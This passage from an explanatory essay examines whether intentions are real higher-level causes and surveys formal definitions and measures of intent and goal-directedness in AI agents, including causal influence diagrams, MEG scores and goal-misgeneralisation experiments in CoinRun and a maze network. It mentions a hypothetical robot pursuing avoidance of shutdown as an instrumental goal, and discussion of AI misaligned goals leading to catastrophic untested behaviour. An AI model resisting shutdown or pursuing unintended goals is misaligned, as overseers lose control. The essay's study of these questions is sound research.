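A variable that records only which class the system is in discards detail but loses no information about the effects of changing it, so it can be a proper causal variable even though it is an aggregate. The equation is too strict for brains, where one realiser might give 90 per cent and another 91. Woodward's "almost all" suggests a looser standard under which small differences don't matter. Northtown easily meets that standard, but Southtown does not.

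*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) questions whether everyday variables often pass this test. In its example, $X_1$ influences $Y_1$, while $Y_2$ influences $X_2$. Suppose we know only the average of the two $X$s and the average of the two $Y$s. Someone who can change only $X_1$ will find that raising the $X$ average changes the $Y$ average, while someone who can change only $Y_2$ will find that raising the $Y$ average changes the $X$ average. So even the direction of causation between the averages depends on what people are able to change. The example shows that a bad grouping can be very misleading, but it doesn't show how common bad groupings are in psychology.

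### Are intentions interchangeable in this way?

Rellihan (2024), in *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation*, argues that mental states fail Woodward's requirements for a cause if we define them by their causes and effects, as *functionalists* do. If pain is by definition whatever makes a creature avoid damage, we can't set the pain and the avoidance independently, so they aren't distinct enough for one to cause the other. And if a human, an octopus and a cyborg can all be in pain, the physical states that realise their pain are not interchangeable. Putting the cyborg's circuit into the human would be more likely to cause a seizure than to make her pull her hand away.

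The first difficulty is serious if an intention is defined as whatever makes a person act. It is less serious for the shopper's intention, because there is evidence for it besides her going out, and she could have had it without going out. The point about cyborgs matters if we want one law that covers every creature with intentions. But to explain why the shopper went out, we only need to compare the patterns of neural firing that could realise her plan in her own brain, just as we might compare shades of red for one pigeon.

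Some evidence suggests that brains work this way over short periods. In 2004, researchers at the California Institute of Technology recorded monkeys' brain activity, worked out which target each animal meant to reach for, and moved a cursor there while the animal kept still. Woodward compared the firing patterns behind such an intention to shades of red, because the behaviour seems to depend on the combined activity of many neurons and not the exact firing of each. However, reading an intention from brain activity is weaker evidence than changing the activity would be, and a plan to reach for a target lasts seconds rather than hours.

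### Experiments that change people's intentions

Psychologists have tested whether changing people's intentions changes their behaviour. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people either to a comparison group or to a treatment, such as a persuasive message about exercise, that succeeded in strengthening their stated intentions. The researchers then compared what the two groups did.

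Webb and Sheeran measured the results in units of $d$, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. The treatments strengthened intentions by 0.66 and changed behaviour by 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75 per cent of the comparison group on intention, but higher than only about 64 per cent on behaviour. Behaviour followed intention less than one might expect, and least where people had little control over what they did or where the behaviour was the kind that becomes a habit.

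Later work on physical activity found a wider gap between intention and behaviour. In the experiments of this kind that Ryan Rhodes and Lori Dickau combined in 2012, intention changed by 0.45 and behaviour by only 0.15.

Researchers in these experiments cannot change an intention in isolation. A message about exercise may also make people more confident or remind them to exercise, and either could affect their behaviour independently of their intention. Webb and Sheeran also included only studies in which the change in intention was statistically significant, which tends to exaggerate that change. If journals were more likely to publish successful studies, the estimated effect on behaviour could also be too large. The results are good evidence that treatments which strengthen intentions change behaviour, but weaker evidence about how much of that change the intention itself causes.

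Also in 2006, Peter Gollwitzer and Sheeran reviewed experiments on *if-then plans*, in which a person decides in advance what will prompt an action. The shopper would make one by telling herself, "If the clock says five, I'll put on my coat." Across 94 tests, such plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. In many of these experiments, the comparison group had the same goal but no such plan. Those experiments test Bratman's theory better than messages about exercise do, because they vary the plan while leaving the desire more or less unchanged.

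An enlarged review of 642 tests, published by Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer in 2024, found average effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Effects outside the laboratory can be modest. In an experiment that Katherine Milkman and colleagues published in 2011, a company sent its employees the times of free flu vaccinations. About 33 per cent of those who got only the times were vaccinated, compared with about 37 per cent of those whose letter also prompted them to write down a date and time. These figures come from clinic records, so they don't depend on people's memories or honesty.

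Research on if-then plans also suggests that "intention", as questionnaires measure it, is like total cholesterol in that the same score can cover states with different effects. Two people can both tick "strongly agree" beside "I intend to get vaccinated" and differ in how likely they are to go, because only one has decided when. The score misses this difference whether we treat the plan as part of how the intention is realised or as something added to it. The score is still useful for prediction, but a psychologist who wants to change behaviour does better with a finer description. This fits Burnston's pluralism.

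### Dennett's stance and real patterns

A sceptic could accept all these results and still say that "intention" is only a convenient way of talking about a complicated brain. Dennett worked on this suggestion for much of his career, and distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the *physical stance*, we use its composition and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume it will work as it is supposed to, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour we can predict well and extensively in this way is an intentional system, and that is all it means to have beliefs and desires.

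In one of Dennett's stories, a Martian who can predict the motion of every particle on Earth competes with a human at prediction. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian reaches the same answer after an enormous calculation, and can't understand how the human did it with so little. Dennett thought that a Martian who knew only the physics would be missing something real, because countless other motions of particles would have ended in the same way. The husband could have taken another road, for example, or bought the wine elsewhere.

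The obvious objection is that an idea can be useful even if what it describes doesn't exist. Sailors find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns round the Earth, and the method works even though there is no such sphere. Intentions may be useful in the same way without being real.

Dennett argued in "Real Patterns" (1991) that a pattern is real, whether or not anyone has noticed it, if it allows a description of the data shorter than a complete list. For example, suppose a picture is made of 900 black and white dots arranged in stripes, with nine dots the wrong colour. It can be described by giving the rule for the stripes and the nine exceptions, instead of listing all 900 dots. If enough dots are the wrong colour, the rule and its exceptions take as long to write out as the full list, and that pattern is no longer there.

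He also used the Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell that is off comes on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is on stays on if two or three are. These rules determine everything that happens. Yet a certain group of five cells, a *glider*, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. The cells themselves don't move, so the glider soon consists of entirely different ones. Somebody who knows about gliders can still predict where one will be in 400 steps without calculating the steps between. The shopper's intention may similarly last through the afternoon while the neurons involved keep changing.

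This answers the objection only in part. The sailor's sphere works because the stars' apparent motion has a simple pattern, but that pattern comes from the Earth's rotation. Successful prediction shows that some real pattern exists, but not what produces it. A pattern also doesn't have to be a cause, as the barometer example shows. Dennett also accepted that two people could describe the same behaviour by different patterns, each with its own exceptions, and that no further fact would settle which description was right. If "she intends to go" is true only in that sense, it is a weaker claim than most people take it to be.

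### Does mechanism leave room for agency?

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, adapts Dennett's approach to avoid this weakness. List treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one, just as a driving licence is evidence that a person can drive but isn't what makes them able to.

List then considers the claim that AI systems are "just mechanistic devices" whose algorithms leave no room for real agency. He replies that describing the algorithm doesn't make a description in terms of goals false, just as describing a person's neurons doesn't show that she voted for no reason. Dennett had made a similar point about people, who are made of cells that are each mindless. If mindless parts ruled out agency, humans wouldn't be agents either.

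This reply succeeds against the general argument from mechanism, including the version Fortnow seems to rely on when he contrasts mechanism with metaphor. It doesn't show that any particular machine is an agent. To decide that, List asks whether goal-like states are *difference-making causes* of what the system does. His example is the intention to vote "yes" by raising an arm. The intention is a difference-making cause if the person would not have raised their arm without the intention, and would have raised it in similar circumstances with the intention. The second condition is much like Woodward's requirement about realisers, since similar circumstances include ones in which the brain is in a slightly different state.

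List also answers the worry that a deterministic program never has a choice. The exact state of every circuit may allow only one next step. But many different circuit states fit the same description of what the program represents and aims at, so several next steps may be consistent with that description. List holds that explanations in terms of choice are about possibilities at this higher level. Some readers will object that a real choice must also be open at the level of the circuits, but whether goals cause behaviour doesn't depend on whether they are right.

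Even with a theory this generous, List avoids counting thermostats and chess computers as agents. He refuses to call a system an agent if an explanation that doesn't mention agency works equally well, much as Bennett did for the thermostat. If a system is so complex that no such explanation is practical, List thinks we may treat it as we treat people. This part of the argument is weaker. As Fortnow says, a program can be hard to explain simply because it is a mess, and our difficulty would then not be evidence that it has goals. List's requirement that behaviour vary systematically with the system's goal-like states is a better criterion, because a messy program would not meet it.

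### Three tests of a higher-level cause

Woodward's account, the cholesterol example and the idea of a real pattern together suggest three tests for whether a state made of many processes is a cause:

1. Changing the state changes the behaviour.
2. The effect is much the same whichever realiser brings the state about.
3. The effect holds in new conditions, including ones that nobody used to identify the state.

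Traffic jams do well on all three tests. Clearing the road gets drivers to work on time, it makes little difference which cars were in the queue, and a jam on a newly built road will hold people up too. Average household size does badly on the second test because its effects depend on what changes it. A town could raise it through more births or through students sharing flats, but only the births would fill the primary schools. Both terms are labels for large collections of things, so being such a label can't be what disqualifies average household size as a cause.

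The shopper's intention passes the first test if talking her out of it keeps her at home, and the experiments suggest that changing people's intentions does change what they do, though often only a little. Everyday explanation has its best evidence on the third test, in predictions such as her detour round a closed street. The second test has the least evidence. Studies of monkeys reaching for targets support it over a few seconds, but if-then plans show that the form in which a person holds an intention can matter a good deal. An intention therefore meets these tests better in someone who has settled when and how to act than in someone who has only resolved to act some day.

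The tests require more of a machine than behaviour that looks purposeful. If the maze agent only follows the left-hand wall, moving the marked square will change where it stops but not the route it follows. If it has a state that represents where the square is, changing that state without changing the maze should send it to a different place.

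## Definitions of intent that can be applied to machines

That experiment requires changing a state inside the agent. Most attempts to define intent for machines require only a change to the agent's situation. They describe the situation as a set of causes and effects, and compare what the agent does before and after the change.

The usual tool is a *causal influence diagram*. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for the things the agent values, and circles for everything else that can vary. An arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides, and any other arrow means that one thing directly affects another.

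A diagram can show Alice's decision about whether to water her plants. An arrow runs from her decision to whether the plants grow, and another runs from there to a diamond for how much she values their growth. Arrows also run from her decision to a diamond for effort and to a circle for whether the floor gets wet. No arrow leaves that circle, because she doesn't care whether the floor gets wet. To calculate with the diagram, researchers add numbers for how likely each effect is and how much each outcome is worth to her.

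### Would a guarantee change the choice?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses such diagrams to define the intention *with which* an agent acts, the last of Anscombe's three headings. On this definition, an agent intends an outcome when a different action would be just as good for the agent if the same outcome were guaranteed under that action.

Suppose Alice values her plants' growth at 5 and the effort of watering them at −1. Watering is then worth 4 in total, and not watering is worth 0 because the plants won't grow. If a neighbour guarantees that the plants will grow whatever she does, not watering is worth 5, so she would stop watering, which means she intended the growth. If the neighbour instead guarantees a wet floor, not watering is still worth 0, so she would still water, which means she did not intend the wet floor.

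The formal definition compares the agent's policy $\pi$ with an alternative $\hat\pi$. It looks for a set of outcomes $Y$, and a set of circumstances $W$ in which to guarantee them, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_{\pi}|W}]$$

The left side is the average value of what the agent actually does. The right side is the average value of the alternative if, in the circumstances $W$, the outcomes in $Y$ turn out as they would have under $\pi$. The inequality is true for growth ($4 \le 5$) and false for the wet floor ($4 \le 0$). But it is also true for growth and the wet floor together ($4 \le 5$), so the definition adds that no smaller $Y$ or $W$ may satisfy it. Growth satisfies it alone, so the definition excludes the wet floor.

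The definition allows sets of outcomes because people often act for several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Suppose Alice gives money to charity at a cost of 5 and gets three benefits worth 4 each: she helps people, looks good to her friends and pays less tax. Giving is therefore worth 7. If she were guaranteed one of these benefits anyway, not giving would be worth only 4, but if she were guaranteed any two, it would be worth 8, more than giving. Each benefit belongs to a pair that passes this test, so she intended all three. She did not intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which is worth nothing to her and is never needed for a set to pass.

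The circumstances $W$ exclude lucky successes. If it rains on half of all days, and Alice can't tell which, her plants grow on the rainy days whether or not she waters them. Guaranteeing growth on the dry days is enough to make not watering the better choice, so she intends growth only on those days. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision causes according to its own picture of the world. In an old philosophical example, a man driving to his uncle's house to murder him is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He does not intend that death, because he thinks the pedestrian is somebody else.

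Means count as intended on this definition. If a robot has to get beans, work the espresso machine and avoid being switched off to fetch coffee, it intends all three, because it would skip any step that somebody else guaranteed. Such steps are *instrumental goals*, which an agent pursues because they help it to reach another goal. Side effects do not count, however certain they are. Hal Ashton, who drew up a list of requirements for a legal definition of machine intent, wanted the law to treat someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money as indirectly intending the deaths. Ward and colleagues deliberately leave out indirect intent, so under their definition neither the bomber nor the man who pumped the poisoned water intends to kill.

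The definition also partly answers Davidson's question about the shopper who wants both milk and relief from the trumpet, but goes out only for the milk. Suppose milk is worth 5 to her, quiet is worth 3 and the walk lowers the total by 1, so going out is worth 7. Staying in would be worth 5 if she were guaranteed milk, 3 if she were guaranteed quiet and 8 if she were guaranteed both. Staying in is better than going out only when both are guaranteed, so the definition counts both as her reasons. It can't represent a desire that she has but doesn't act on, because it assumes that an agent acts on everything it values.

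A second, behavioural version of the definition avoids this problem. It depends on whether the agent's behaviour changes when somebody guarantees the outcome, regardless of what outcomes are worth. If a delivery of milk keeps the shopper at home and a silent flatmate doesn't, then she was going for the milk. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent makes the best choice in every altered situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Otherwise, they can disagree.

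### Tests on a game-playing agent and a language model

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural version to CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Earlier experimenters trained an agent on this game and then put the coin elsewhere, and the agent ran past it to the end. Even when the coin was directly in its path, so that it was bound to get it, the agent carried on to the end. By the behavioural definition, getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for what it did. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had a coin in front of it, so by the same definition it did intend to get the coin. This difference in aim would not have shown on the standard levels, where the coin is at the end.

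The other tests used GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to get emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that it had intended the user to get medical attention. They also instructed it to make a user say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit until the user said the word. If the user said "apple", it kept hinting. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

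In one test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations for the refusal. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions as a recipe for C-4 until the user mentioned C-4, much as the nephew failed to recognise his uncle. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the added sentence changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless.

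Either way, the added sentence named an explosive as well as guaranteeing an outcome. Psychologists had the same difficulty when they tried to change people's intentions and nothing else. The heart attack test is open to the same doubt, because "an ambulance is on its way" guarantees help but may also change what advice is medically sensible. The banana test is more convincing, because the "apple" version changed the conversation in a similar way without stopping the hints.

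These tests also differ from the definition, which depends on whether an agent changes its *policy*, its whole rule for acting. GPT-4's weights stayed the same between prompts, and only its output changed. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how the idea of a policy applies to language models, and for their demonstrations they count any difference in the meaning of the output as a change of policy. By that standard, a thermostat intends the room to be warm, since it switches the heater off when somebody lights a fire. The tests therefore show only that GPT-4's behaviour depended on particular outcomes. To show more, they would need something like Bennett's unity condition, which requires that no single mechanical rule account for all the behaviour.

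### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

The definition gives a yes-or-no answer, but a system may pursue an outcome only some of the time. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score instead. The score is based on Dennett's intentional stance and measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

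To do this they need to know what pursuing a goal predicts. A perfect pursuer always makes the best choice, but a clumsy one may have the same goal. So for every possible level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches that level while being as random as possible in all other ways. The idea is to assume nothing about the agent except its goal and its degree of skill. Mathematicians call the amount of randomness *entropy*, hence the name *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. The score of a policy $\pi$ for a goal $U$ is

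$$\mathrm{MEG}_{U}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

Here $D$ is a decision, $|D|$ is the number of options, and $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the agent observes before deciding. The first logarithm measures how well a goal-pursuing policy $\pi'$ predicts the choice, and the second measures how well a random guess does. Taking the maximum selects the level of skill that fits best.

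In their simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, left or right with equal chance. It can see the cheese and takes one step. Suppose it heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting policy also heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time, so the first part of the score is

$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$$

A blind guess between two options gives $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. The score is the difference, 0.19 *nats* (the unit of information used with natural logarithms). A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores $0 - (-0.69) = 0.69$, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

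The score measures the evidence that the mouse is seeking cheese. Each time the perfect mouse finds the cheese, that result is twice as likely if the mouse is seeking cheese as if it is moving at random, and 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Over ten runs, the results are about 1,000 times as likely if the mouse is seeking cheese. For the mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time, they are typically about 7 times as likely.

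Scores from different tasks are not comparable, because bigger tasks can provide more evidence. An agent that makes ten moves with four options each can score up to 13.9. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that doubling all the values does not change the score, and that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because assuming that it wants cheese but is perfectly bad at getting it predicts every step. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign would fix this. A more serious problem is that the score applies only to a particular goal in a particular set of situations. If the cheese were always on the right, a mouse that always went right would score 0.69 both for wanting cheese and for wanting to be on the right. Only moving the cheese would distinguish the two goals, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

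When researchers don't know what goal a system might have, they can score a family of goals and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues have in mind cases such as a content recommender that may be influencing its users' preferences in an unknown way. But a wider family is more likely to include a goal that fits, so a high score means less.

Chiappetta and Mahari propose a quite different kind of score, meant to help regulators match oversight to the system. Evaluators would mark a system from 0 to 4 on each of the five features in their definition of intentionality, one of which is purpose, and average the marks. They say the proposal still needs validation. The averaging looks like a mistake, because a system with no stable purpose could get 0 on that feature and 4 on the others, and its average of 3.2 would put it in the second-highest of their five levels. Cano Córdoba's "intention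 quotient", from *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), has a narrower use. It is for investigating, after an autonomous system has done harm, how far its behaviour was aimed at that result.

### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. This definition excludes a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. Judged only by results, the rock seems to pursue the goal of stopping the water perfectly, but they point out that it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

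Their example is a mouse on ice. It chooses left or right and goes that way three times out of four, but otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. If the ice were so slippery that the mouse went the wrong way three times out of four, the two probabilities would swap, and a mouse that had had time to learn this should choose left. If it does, the cheese's location and the ice are among the reasons for its choice.

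This is a strict test, and the maze agent probably fails it. The agent goes round a blocked corridor because it can see the block. But if somebody secretly swapped its controls so that "left" moved it right, it would steer into walls, because its policy stopped changing when training ended. A thermostat also fails, because if it were connected to a cooler instead of a heater, it would keep making a cold room colder.

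Kenton and colleagues reply that the system that *made* the policy would pass. If the maze agent were retrained with swapped controls, it would learn the new ones, just as engineers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat. So they count the training process as an agent, but generally not the trained policy. They think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. Bennett's account of the hunting animal similarly requires that its methods exist *because* they catch rabbits.

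Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, look for traces of an agent in data. For example, the weather and a heater may both affect the temperature of a room, while the weather has no effect on the heater. If records show that the heater is on whenever the weather is bad, and that the room is always comfortable, something must be linking the weather to the heater. A likely candidate is a person who turns the heater on when the room would otherwise be cold.

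To represent this, Compagno and Zennaro make two copies of the causal model. One describes what would have happened if nobody had interfered, and the other describes what did happen. An *intentional intervention* sets the heater in the second copy according to the temperature in the first. On this account, an intention is a relation between the actual world and the world as it would have been, not an additional cause. They cite Anscombe in support.

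The same method can distinguish an aim from a side effect. Smoking gives pleasure and leaves tar in the lungs. If smokers would quit if smoking gave no pleasure, but would continue if it left no tar, then pleasure is their aim and the tar is a side effect. This resembles the guarantee test, except that the experimenter removes the outcome instead of supplying it.

Compagno and Zennaro object that earlier models turn intention into a variable, which creates a loop in which an effect causes the action that produces it. They mention the work of Ward and colleagues in this connection, but the objection doesn't fit it well, because those diagrams have no loops and none of their shapes stands for an intention. Compagno and Zennaro's own method assumes that the agent knows the true causal structure of its surroundings, and its proofs cover only very simple diagrams. A thermostat would also leave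 exactly the same records as the person in the house, so the method detects feedback control, whether or not anyone intends anything.

### Intending without a model of the world

Some artificial agents plan by searching for a good sequence of actions, using a model that predicts what each action would lead to. *Model-free* agents learn by trial and error what to do in each situation, without learning to predict what will happen next. Can a model-free agent intend anything if it doesn't predict what its actions will bring about?

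In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that model-free reinforcement learning agents can act intentionally. They compare these agents to people acting from habit, whose actions philosophers often count as intentional.

Ashton and Franklin then try a definition from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. A person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want the result, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. An agent's training signal, which rewards some results and not others, could stand in for wanting. If an action often led to the reward in training, the agent became more likely to choose it, and this could perhaps stand in for believing, though Ashton and Franklin admit that "perhaps we are stretching belief too far". They also consider Duff's other test, whether the agent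 would regard the action as a failure if the result didn't come about. Many model-free agents estimate the reward they can expect, and receiving less might count as disappointment.

They eventually reach the more modest conclusion that we may be able to call such agents intentional only when we consider them together with the environment that trained them. Kenton and colleagues reached almost the same conclusion. This view may suit a court that wants to know why a system behaves as it does. It is less useful to someone facing the system now, because the training is over and the policy is acting on its own.

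*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Jon Richens and Tom Everitt, 2024) makes the dispute less stark by showing mathematically how to recover a causal model of an environment from the choices of an agent that copes well with changes to it. In outline, the method mixes two versions of the environment and finds the mixture at which the agent changes its choice. Suppose that going left is better by 1 point in a version we understand, and going right is better by an unknown amount in another. If the agent switches to the right when the unknown version makes up a fifth of the mixture, the unknown amount must be 4, since $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8 \times 1$. Repeating this for different changes reveals how the environment works.

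An agent that adapts well enough to pass demanding tests of intent therefore has, in some form, the information that a world model contains, even if its designers didn't give it one. But the result is about how the agent's choices change across altered environments. If the agent chooses correctly only because someone retrains it for each environment, the information may be spread across the series of retrained policies rather than contained in any one of them. There is a stronger case that an agent has its own intention if it adapts without retraining.

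### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system.

Rajcic and Søgaard first test MEG on two unusual cases. In one, a mouse looks for cheese in a corridor that has none, so it behaves no differently from a mouse wandering about. In the other, a mouse wants to reach a black hole and both directions lead into one, so it succeeds whichever way it goes. They worry that any behaviour then counts as fully goal-directed. But every policy does equally well in both cases, so knowing the goal doesn't help predict the behaviour, and the formula gives 0. They notice this for the missing cheese, and object that 0 is also the highest score available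 there. But if MEG measures evidence, 0 is the right answer, because we can't learn whether a mouse likes cheese by watching it where there is none.

A stronger objection is that the score doesn't separate motivation from ability. A mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 whether it is very keen but has a poor sense of smell, or has a good sense of smell but isn't very hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard mention one remedy, which is to measure first what a system can do and then how much of that ability it uses.

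Their main conceptual objection is that it is hard to say in general how specific a goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, a certain kind of cheese, any cheese, or any food, and it might want it now or be satisfied with getting it tomorrow. We can always make the description of a goal more detailed by adding another condition.

This is a real difficulty, but an experimenter can often settle a particular question of this kind with a test, such as offering mozzarella. If two descriptions of a goal imply different behaviour in some situation, they can be tested there. If they never do, the choice between them matters little. Nobody can run every test, so our knowledge of a goal will always be incomplete. It is equally incomplete for people. The shopper wants milk, but she may never have considered whether she would accept goat's milk, and there may be no answer until somebody offers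 her some.

The example of the two mice raises a different problem, because both smell the same cheese and each decides where to go partly based on what the other does. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Arrows then run from each mouse's decision to the other's, forming a loop, which ordinary causal influence diagrams don't allow. Game theory offers ways round this, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a measure built for one agent in an environment that doesn't respond to it may fail badly when agents respond to one another, as AI agents increasingly do. But a quantity can be very hard to compute and still be objective. They concede something like this when they write that "absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence".

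They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's raw internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not directly encode goals, because so many different arrangements can achieve the same thing. But running a network on a few examples would show which task it had learned. Since its internal numbers determine what it does, they must contain that information, and the program failed to extract it.

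The claim that there is "no objective measure" is partly right, because MEG depends on a choice of goal, a set of situations and a diagram, and there is no score for how goal-directed a system is in general. But a measure can be relative without being a matter of opinion. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and people who agree on which they mean will get the same answer. Likewise, two researchers who agree on the corridor and the cheese will both get 0.19. Choosing the diagram requires judgement, and a bad choice can mislead, as bad groupings of variables did in the previous section. Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions, and their arguments support this advice better than they support their paper's title.

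They would prefer to watch how groups of agents behave in realistic simulations, without attributing goals to them. Simulations would help with the two mice. But one feature they propose to look for is persistence, and an observer who reports that an agent persisted has to say what it kept trying to do, which attributes a goal to it.

### Predicting what nobody has seen

Even a measure that everyone accepted might leave out what we most want to know about an AI system. The online essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) explains agency in terms of Dennett's intentional stance. In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah mostly agreed with this as an account of the human concept of agency, but thought it insufficient for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want.

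His reason was that people who argue that AI poses a catastrophic risk are predicting *new* behaviour. They expect a system's wrong goal to lead it to do something in the world that it never did in testing. If "it has the goal" means only that the goal predicts the behaviour we have seen, that gives us no reason to expect the goal to predict behaviour we haven't seen, such as causing human extinction. Shah thought the argument needed more, such as details of the system's mechanism, trends across many systems, or knowledge of the kinds of solution training tends to produce.

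The essay's author replied that one can also require the goal to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, but that having grounds to expect this takes a description that matches the causes of the behaviour, and therefore further assumptions about how the system works. Shah agreed.

On the standard levels of CoinRun, the hypothesis that the agent wants the coin would have predicted its route very well, and so would have had a high MEG score, but the prediction failed as soon as somebody moved the coin. The tests that Ward and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues propose are an improvement, because they change the situation on purpose instead of waiting for it to change. They still cover only the changes that somebody has thought of and can safely try. Nobody can safely give a system control of a power grid to see what it would do, so confidence about such cases has to rest partly on knowing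 what inside the system produces its behaviour.

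## Goals inside trained networks

Researchers can read every number a trained network computes, overwrite any of them, and run the network again on the same input, which neuroscientists can rarely do with a brain. Training adjusts numbers called *weights*, which normally stay fixed once training ends. The network also computes new numbers for each input, called *activations*. If a network literally has a goal, some pattern in its activations should pass the three tests of a higher-level cause: changing the pattern changes the behaviour, the effect is much the same however the pattern comes about, and the effect holds in new conditions.

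### How training can produce the wrong goal

A network may not have learned the goal that its makers rewarded. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, so it can't distinguish between policies that behave identically in training. In the standard levels of CoinRun, a policy earns the same 10 points whether it heads for the coin, heads for the wall just beyond it or simply keeps going right.

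Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that stay skilful in new conditions but pursue something other than what earned them reward in training. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, and it can happen even if the designers chose exactly the right reward. It requires training varied enough to teach real skill, and an unintended goal that coincided with the reward throughout training. The unintended goal is often easier to learn than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about having descendants.

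They trained the agent that ran past the coin after they moved it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way still got the coin in 59 per cent of test levels. But a character can run into a coin without seeking it, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent. The small difference may have come from better dodging of monsters and lava.

To find out what the agent was pursuing instead, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall at the end. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stopped there, but this one went through all 114 times it reached the wall. Training had also produced a *critic*, a component that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Its estimates were highest at the wall and, across 950 images, were much the same whether or not a coin was in view. The part of the system that chose actions had therefore learned to go right, while the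 critic had learned to assign high value to the wall.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) reports signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin. If that is right, the agent's many successes in training were never attempts to get the coin.

In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It had learned to pursue the instrumental goal of collecting keys even when that no longer helped it open chests.

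More varied training can prevent such errors. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level could cope with coins anywhere. But designers have to guess which features that appear together in the training levels might appear separately later.

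These experiments don't show that the agents plan. Langosco and colleagues note that they have not demonstrated a network that searches internally for ways to reach an objective. "Keep going right" might be a goal or a fixed habit, and the difference would lie in the network's internal workings.

### Moving the cheese inside a network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that Langosco's team had trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million weights and is a real counterpart of the maze agent. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes steers the mouse to it and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

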